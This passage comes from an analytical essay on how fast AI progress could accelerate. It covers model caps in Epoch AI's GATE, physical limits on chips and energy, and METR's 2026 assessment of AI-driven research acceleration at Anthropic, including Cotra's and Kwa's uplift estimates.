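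The seven inputs that Davidson found most important for the speed of this transition include neither a software nor a hardware cap, which makes sense given how far away the software limit was. *GATE* describes how he arrived at that limit. His median estimate was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, about 12 OOMs more than human learning takes. A transition that covers four OOMs, partly through more and better chips, ends long before software reaches its limit.

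The estimate of 10³⁶ now looks much too high. When Davidson reran the model with a median of about 10³¹, the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, and the transition took 1.7 years instead of 2.9. The comparison with the brain would then cap software progress at only 7 OOMs, or at 4 with the 10²⁸ operations that Davidson and Houlden later assumed.

### The caps in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* models how investment leads to automation and automation to economic growth. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. As training runs grow, AI can do more tasks, which raises output and gives the planner more to invest.

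Several frictions slow this loop. Chips lose about 30% of their value for AI work each year through wear and obsolescence. Expanding the stock quickly also costs more than expanding it slowly, because suppliers of factories, equipment and materials can't keep up. With the cost formula's default exponent of 4 and its timescale set to one year, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 16% more per chip than the normal price. Doubling the stock in a year costs almost four times the normal price per chip, and tripling it costs ten times. So even if AI makes the world much richer, much of the extra spending on chips goes on higher prices.

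Research progress in *GATE* depends on spending rather than directly on the amount of AI labour, and doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. The model leaves out AI's effect on research outside software and hardware. Epoch AI explains that including it would often produce faster-than-exponential growth, which implies unlimited future consumption and makes the planner's problem hard to solve. *GATE* therefore has no singularity partly by design, so the lack of one isn't evidence against the explosions in Davidson and colleagues' model.

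*GATE* also sets explicit caps on software and hardware. As either approaches its maximum, its growth rate falls in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude left. Halfway to the cap, progress is half as fast as it would be without the cap.

For software, the default cap is a 10,000-fold improvement on 2025 according to the list of parameters, but 100,000-fold according to the explanation that follows it. The permitted range runs from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. Epoch AI calls the number "highly speculative" and bases it on three rough arguments:

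- A theoretical result about how many parameters a network needs suggests that a leading image-recognition model could have been trained with about 10 OOMs less computing power.
- The comparison with the human brain gives Davidson's 12 OOMs.
- Algorithms have improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that they will improve by another 4.

The default is close to the last of these, which is a prediction that progress will continue at least that far, not an estimate of a limit. The other two arguments do estimate limits, and both estimates are above the top of the permitted range. If Davidson and Houlden are right that software will improve by about 3 OOMs by 2030, a cap of 4 OOMs would be mostly used up by then, leaving little for automated researchers to find.

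The effect of choosing a different cap depends on how fast research is going. The table applies *GATE*'s formula to ten years of software progress. Without a cap, software would improve by 0.4 OOMs a year (the historical rate Epoch AI uses) in the middle column and ten times as fast in the last column.

| Software cap | Gain in ten years at the historical rate | Gain in ten years at ten times that rate |
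|---|---|---|
| 50-fold (1.7 OOMs) | 1.5 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| 10,000-fold (4 OOMs) | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 100,000-fold (5 OOMs) | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 million-fold (8 OOMs) | 3.1 | 7.9 |
| None | 4 | 40 |

At the historical rate, raising the software cap from 4 to 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) adds only 0.6 OOMs over the decade. At ten times that rate, it nearly doubles the total, because software gets close to the cap the modeller chose. The discrepancy between 10,000 and 100,000 in *GATE*'s documentation would therefore hardly affect a forecast of gradual progress, but in an explosion it would change the result tenfold.

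The hardware cap has a firmer basis because it starts from an estimate of how energy-efficient chips of the current type could become. A dollar's worth of AI chips can now do about 10¹⁸ operations a year. *GATE* sets the maximum at 10²³, a gain of 5 orders of magnitude, with a range from 3 to 7. Epoch AI follows a procedure of Davidson's and multiplies the most operations a chip could do per joule, about 5 × 10¹⁵, by the number of joules a dollar could buy. This gives about 10²⁴ operations per dollar, or about 10²³ a year over ten years of use.

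Two choices make this calculation generous. It assumes that electricity will cost a cent per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the current price. It also uses the efficiency limit for low-precision, 4-bit numbers, while the figure for today's chips is for 16-bit numbers, which take more energy to process. *GATE* estimates the 16-bit limit at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. With that limit and today's electricity price, the maximum falls to about 10²¹ operations a year per dollar, which is 3 OOMs above current chips and at the bottom of the range.

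## Physical limits on chips and energy

*GATE* caps hardware at the computing power per dollar that chips of the current type could reach, but physics allows much more. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that better chips could increase effective compute by about six orders of magnitude, and that more energy could add five on Earth, or 14 if AI used the sun's entire output. With the 12 orders of magnitude expected from software, the total is 23 or 32. These limits are distant, so over the next few years shortages of memory, factories and electrical power will affect the pace of AI progress much more.

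### Landauer's limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information always releases at least this much heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K), E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can power at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought rounds this to 3 × 10²⁰. Colder chips wouldn't help, because refrigeration would use at least as much energy as the chips saved.

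To convert erasures into arithmetic, Forethought considers an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one, which erases eight of the sixteen input bits. Allowing a little extra for intermediate steps gives ten erasures per operation, which permits 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, which left room for a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs.

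The assumption of ten erasures per operation is the most doubtful part of this calculation. It counts only the difference between an operation's inputs and its output, but an ordinary circuit discards information at nearly every gate. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An 8-bit version needs roughly four times as many parts. If each part discarded about one bit, the limit would fall to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule, 5.5 OOMs above the 2025 figure.

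Newer chips barely change the result. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of the company's 2026 Rubin chips can do 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. That is 7 × 10¹² per joule, counting the power for cooling and everything else on the site. If the chips use 40% of that power, the share Epoch AI reported in *AI energy use* in December 2025, counting only their power gives about 1.8 × 10¹³ operations per joule. This leaves 6.2 to 6.6 orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

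### What ordinary chips can reach

Nearly all of today's processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, which can't get close to Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS can reach at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy for an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, a leading chip at the time, achieved 1.4 × 10¹², about 207 times fewer. Forethought's figure of 2 OOMs for current chip technology comes from this estimate.

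By Forethought's method, a 4-bit operation needs about five erasures, so Landauer's limit would allow about 15,000 times more operations per joule than Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS. Three things explain most of the gap:

- If a transistor stored only the minimum energy, random heat would keep flipping it. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and the middle of that range is about 60 times Landauer's minimum.
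- They estimate that an operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The middle value, 300, is 60 times the five erasures.
- Charging the wires between transistors costs about as much energy again.

Multiplying these gives about 7,000. The remaining factor of two comes from averaging over the uncertainty, since either the transistors or the wires could use much more energy than the middle estimate.

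The uncertainty is large, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five. Reaching the middle estimate would also require much smaller transistors or lower voltages than the industry has planned. Its 2022 roadmap projected that the spacing of transistor gates would shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that supply voltages would fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the formula gives only about 11 times the efficiency of the H100, well short of the hoped-for 2 OOMs.

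Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible circuit keeps enough of its intermediate results to reconstruct its inputs, so in principle it has no minimum energy use. It can clear those intermediate results by running the computation backwards, which takes extra steps.

The harder problem is electrical, because today's transistors discharge abruptly and turn most of their stored energy into heat, even where no information is lost. Adiabatic circuits charge and discharge gradually to recover this energy, and they lose less of it the more slowly they run. Ho and colleagues consider this very challenging in digital CMOS, partly because it would require redesigning the devices to avoid differences in signal arrival times.

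At current prices, companies also have little reason to accept slower chips. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. In an ideal adiabatic design, running at a tenth of the speed would save about 90% of the electricity, but a company would need ten chips to do the work of one. Slower chips make sense only if chips become much cheaper relative to energy, as they might if robots built them.

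### Energy from the Earth and the sun

Forethought started from an estimate that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and supposed that this share could rise about 100-fold, to 10–30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or 5.5 orders of magnitude more, which Forethought rounded down to 5.

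The starting share now looks too low. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used around 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. A rise from there to 10–30% would be only 20- to 60-fold, and the total on Earth would be between 4.8 and 5.3 OOMs. The data are poor, but this hardly matters for a total of about 5 OOMs. Our World in Data compares two estimates of the electricity all data centres used in 2025, 485 and 788 terawatt-hours. The higher one includes cryptocurrency mining, but they differ by only 0.2 OOMs.

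The lower estimate for data centres is about 1.5% of the world's electricity, which implies that the world uses about 3.7 terawatts on average. A factor of 3,000 would raise that to about 11,000 terawatts. Solar panels that convert 25% of average sunlight would have to cover about 260 million square kilometres to supply this much, but the Earth has only 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering 1% of the land with these panels would supply about 17 times as much electricity as the world uses now.

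The sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which is the basis for the last 9 orders of magnitude. Capturing that energy would take a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun.

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, operations per joule and joules, so the OOMs add up:

| Source of improvement | Forethought, March 2025 | With 2026 figures |
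|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 OOMs | 12 OOMs |
| Chips, up to Landauer's limit | 6 | 6.2 to 6.6 |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | 4.8 to 5.3 |
| **Total on Earth** | 23 | 23 to 24 |
| Rest of the sun's output | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | 32 | 32 to 33 |

If chips never get beyond CMOS, both totals fall by about 4 orders of magnitude. Even 19 orders of magnitude would allow more than six jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if each jump still took three orders of magnitude.

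### Moving data

Moving data constrains chips long before they reach these limits. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation on a chip from the early 2020s takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a single bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the operation.

The speed of data transfer also limits performance. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin chip can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. Each second, its memory can supply 19 trillion 8-bit numbers, its links to the other chips in a 72-chip rack can carry 3 trillion, and its network connection beyond the rack can carry 0.45 trillion. To run at full speed, the chip has to do at least 900 operations for each number from its own memory, 5,800 for each from elsewhere in the rack, and 39,000 for each from another rack.

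The time chips take to exchange data limits how many can usefully work on one training run, because they have to combine their results at every update to the model. If a company splits the same update among twice as many chips, each has half as much arithmetic to do but may have about as much data to exchange, and eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting. Companies can keep the chips busy by processing more training data in each update, but beyond some point the extra data adds little to what the model learns.

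Distance between data centres is a weaker limit, at least for training runs of the current length. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. If a run needed a million updates, each requiring one round trip, the delays would add up to about eight hours. That is negligible in a three-month run, but it would rule out the training runs of a few hours that the fastest intelligence explosions might need.

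Forecasters have overestimated the memory bottleneck before. Sarah Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, noted that ordinary computer memory had sped up 30-fold in 20 years, while arithmetic had sped up 90,000-fold. She calculated that if memory remained the constraint, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive in about 2040.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Constantin mentioned ways around the memory bottleneck, including faster stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often, but the forecast assumed that memory would keep improving at its old rate.

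### Shortages of memory, buildings and power

The stacked memory, called high-bandwidth memory, has since become scarce itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that this memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit, limited AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) describes a memory shortage that developed within six months and will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

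Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, despite the shortage, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still doubling every nine months. But the shortage may have slowed growth, and nobody can end it quickly. *GATE* assumes that new chip factories take about two years to start production, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about as long to build.

Experts disagree more about power. Grid connections are slow, and orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, leaving manufacturers struggling to keep up. To be reliable, a data centre that generates its own power from gas needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, and thinks bottlenecks have made much faster growth less likely.

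Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, thinks American power supply will probably keep up, because companies that can afford the chips can afford the electricity. The H100 figures support this. Even if electricity prices tripled, the combined cost of the chip and its power would rise by less than 20%. There are also ways to get power sooner:

- xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines.
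- If data centres cut their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts. That is close to the demand from data centres that some expect in 2030.
- A training run that needs more than the 7 gigawatts of the largest American power plant could use several sites.

The two outlooks imply quite different amounts of compute. Ostrovsky writes that if recent trends continue, AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA forecasts an average of about 108 gigawatts for all data centres worldwide, with AI using only about half of that. Money can speed up delivery of turbines and transformers, but only to a point, so the IEA's forecast seems safer for the next few years and Ostrovsky's argument seems stronger after that.

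On current trends, the electricity supply would become a limit fairly soon. AI's power use has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, AI would go from using 0.5% of today's electricity supply to 20% in a little over five years. Chips are getting about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, they would reach the CMOS limit in about 13 to 15 years and the Landauer limit in more than 40.

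### Dettmers's case that the easy gains are spent

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for techniques for running AI models with low-precision numbers, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that people who expect superintelligence forget that "computation is physical". As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources but moving data takes relatively more, so most of a chip's area goes to memory. A chip with very fast arithmetic would be easy to build, but its memory couldn't supply data fast enough to keep up.

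Dettmers thinks chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that can each be added only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and the move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Dettmers expects improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027, leaving one or two more years of scaling, and thinks the transformer is close to physically optimal. A superintelligence would therefore find little left to improve, and each further step would take exponentially more resources.

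Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar rose about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It measures performance in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by their precision, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as companies switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

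Dettmers's argument about precision is stronger. A Rubin chip does almost nine times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones, and there isn't much room below four bits. Tom's Hardware reports NVIDIA's claim that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell for 4-bit training and 5 times as fast for running models. In *Vera Rubin NVL72*, chuanli11 (2026) says that without special optimisation, most workloads will probably run only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the last Blackwell systems. That is still substantial progress for one generation.

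The prediction about scaling has another year to run, but scaling shows no sign of stopping yet. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. The rise has been linear while training compute has grown exponentially, which fits Dettmers's view that linear progress needs exponential resources. But like Naam's similar argument, this doesn't rule out an explosion, because an AI workforce could also grow exponentially.

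Dan Fu, a vice president at the AI cloud company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. According to the summary of his reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Models also lag behind hardware, since those of late 2025 were trained on older chips.

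Low utilisation leaves room for better software to get more out of existing chips, but only up to fivefold in training, or 0.7 OOMs. It also partly supports Dettmers, because chips often sit idle waiting for data. More recent figures suggest companies are using some of this room. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

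### Human intelligence and the limits of physics

Dettmers also argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a mother couldn't absorb enough nutrients during pregnancy to feed both her own brain and a much larger fetal brain. Dettmers thinks digital computers are close to the same kind of limit.

The human brain is limited by the energy one body can supply, but data centres are not. The brain uses about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, it does 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about four times what the Rubin data centre achieves with 4-bit numbers, but about a hundredth of the CMOS limit that Ho and colleagues calculate. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for the brain is uncertain enough that these comparisons could be off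 by a factor of 100 in either direction.

On the central estimate, the 40,000 chips in that data centre match the raw computation of about 1.4 million brains, or 280,000 at 20% utilisation. So physics probably doesn't prevent AI from overtaking human researchers, even on chips that companies can buy now. Whether it happens depends on finding software that uses the chips as effectively as the brain uses its neurons.

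However, a distant ceiling doesn't make rapid progress likely. The 23 orders of magnitude are compatible with a two-year explosion and with a century of steady progress. A two-year bottleneck would only delay progress over a decade, but it would last through all of a one-year software explosion. The companies involved would then have to rely on the chips they already had and those already in production.

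### From better AI to a changed world

Even extremely fast AI progress might take a long time to change the physical world. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that growth in physical production will start later and be slower than the intelligence explosion, partly because producing millions of robots would take years.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that AI could quickly far surpass human experts once it automates AI research, but questions the common claim that molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light would follow within a year or two. Whether they would depends on how hard each technology is to develop, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. For many technologies, physical experiments are a large part of the difficulty. A new chip-making process, for example, has to run on real equipment before anyone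 knows whether it works, and thinking faster doesn't shorten that step.

Calculations about physical limits can show that a technology is possible long before anyone can build it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, and one first did so 41 years later. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the number, speed and abilities of AI workers, and estimate how long development would take.

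Epoch AI knows of only one public example, a study of energy by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that it could double in size on the scale of weeks. Increasing the electricity supply 3,000-fold requires about 12 doublings, which would take less than a year at four weeks each, or about 35 years at three years each.

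## Measured acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

Most of the growth models so far start from an AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company. No company has reached that point, but AI already does part of the work, so outsiders can try to measure whether progress has sped up and how much of the change AI caused. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

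### An index rising almost twice as fast

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined the company's own figures for benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

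The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
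| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The team was not unanimous in its overall judgement, which is based on the removed evidence as well as the index. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade, and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because an index of this kind has no natural unit. When a new model solves problems that no earlier model could solve, somebody has to decide how much harder those problems are. The same test results show that progress has accelerated if the problems are judged much harder, but show hardly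 any acceleration if they are judged slightly harder. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so the data don't rule out 1.1.

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make its own scores the better guide.

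### A jump or a faster trend

The acceleration could also have been a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, a larger kind of model than its earlier Opus series, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that one could make this case from the public models alone.

METR's access let it include models that Anthropic had never released. It dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The additional models continued the steeper trend, which a single jump can't explain. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had recently published, to 1.9.

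A combination of the two is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's published graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, without the underlying data, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matches the data quite well. Whether part of the gain was a jump matters for forecasting, because a jump raises the average speed of the past year without adding to the next year's.

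### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that other factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it.

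The interviews that Brinsa describes give mixed evidence about how much AI contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

So far, AI has mostly sped up human researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described early signs that this could change soon.

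### What readers can't check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that it had relied on removed evidence, but not what the evidence was. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

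Growth models most need a figure for algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. With the figure, an outsider could calculate how much faster software was improving without using a benchmark index. The details might show whether scarce compute was already holding researchers back. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but acknowledges that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thorough that analysis was.

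Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the removals made them harder to check.

METR disclosed two other facts that bear on its independence. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access.

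### Anthropic's threshold

The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, as summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

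Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

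Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. On METR's central figures, the case is close. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR also compares against a 19-month average, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

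### From overall progress to researchers' labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

The first separates software from computing power. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. If each normally supplies half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast as usual for the overall rate of progress to double. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the acceleration may be smaller than it seems and AI may not have caused all of it.

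Next, Cotra separates labour from experiments. If the two have equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden assume, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. If chips were as hard to replace in AI research as capital is in manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4), tripling the pace would take about 22 times the labour instead of 9.

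The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the labour uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose software normally triples each year and β is 0.5. After four months at three times the usual speed, software is 2.1 times better than it would otherwise have been. Keeping up that speed then takes 2.1 times as much labour as at the start, so the required uplift rises from 9 to 19. At twice the usual speed, it rises from 4 to about 6. Cotra's estimate of the current uplift, about 10, is between the 6 and the 19.

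Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day in the outside world. Under Davidson and Houlden's equation, matching that effect would take about 46 times as many people, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it however many people it hired.

The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for other values that METR considers possible, assuming that software normally supplies half of progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

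| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by either the first row or the last, though the two rows imply labour uplifts that differ almost tenfold. Cotra calls the estimate of 10 very uncertain. The main support for it outside the calculation is that Anthropic's staff say their best internal model makes them about 12 times faster.

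### Trials and surveys

That figure comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR gave the polls little weight because people had hardly thought about their answers. Self-reported uplift has also risen very quickly. In November 2025, heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of over 3. The LessWrong commenter wunan quoted a METR researcher who suspected that even those figures were inflated. By March 2026 the median in Anthropic's staff survey was 4, and by October the average in the Slack polls was 12.

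Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind the March figure and how long respondents had spent answering it. Redwood Research thought that if Anthropic didn't consider the survey meaningful, it should say so or leave such surveys out of its reports. Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress.

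Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, used a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

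The best-known evidence of poor calibration is METR's randomised trial from early 2025, which randomly decided for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used tools from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it is still relevant as evidence about self-reports. The developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made the same error, the March figure of 4 would be about 2.7 and the October figure of 12 would be a little over 8. But nobody knows whether they do, and they have far more practice with AI than the developers had.

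METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and had trouble interpreting the results. By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, as a randomised trial requires for some tasks. If the people who benefit most stay away, the measured speed-up is too low. METR (2026) also reports in its February update that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and that it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but considered its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

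### An estimate from code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift from code output rather than self-reports. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, a simple model that weights coding and other work equally gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

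The overall uplift depends little on how well code can replace other work. It is about 2.8 if the two are poor substitutes and 3.1 if they are good ones. If they are poor substitutes, researchers spend the time they save on other things, so an eightfold rise in code implies that AI has made coding about 23 times faster. If they are good substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speed-up is enough to produce the same rise.

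The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they used AI. Correcting for that, and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, lowers the uplift to around 2. Researchers also produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's example is a colleague's tool for diagramming a project's dependencies. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

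Kwa's figures can also be used to track the uplift over time. The table calculates labour uplift as the square root of code output, then applies the first two steps of Cotra's calculation in reverse, with software supplying half of progress.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
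| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The low figure for late 2025 is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered then. The later figures are well below the 1.9 from the benchmark index. AI help with work other than coding would close part of the gap. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, but overall progress would still be only about 1.4 times as fast. To reach 1.9 through labour alone, the uplift would have had to average almost 8 over the year, and judging by code, it was below 2 at the start.

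This suggests that AI's help with research has grown very quickly since the spring, that non-AI causes did more than METR thinks, or that the index overstates the acceleration. It could also mean that labour matters more than equal weighting implies. Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimate Kwa uses, gives labour a slightly higher weight of 0.55, but that isn't enough to change the conclusion.

### Why the measurements disagree

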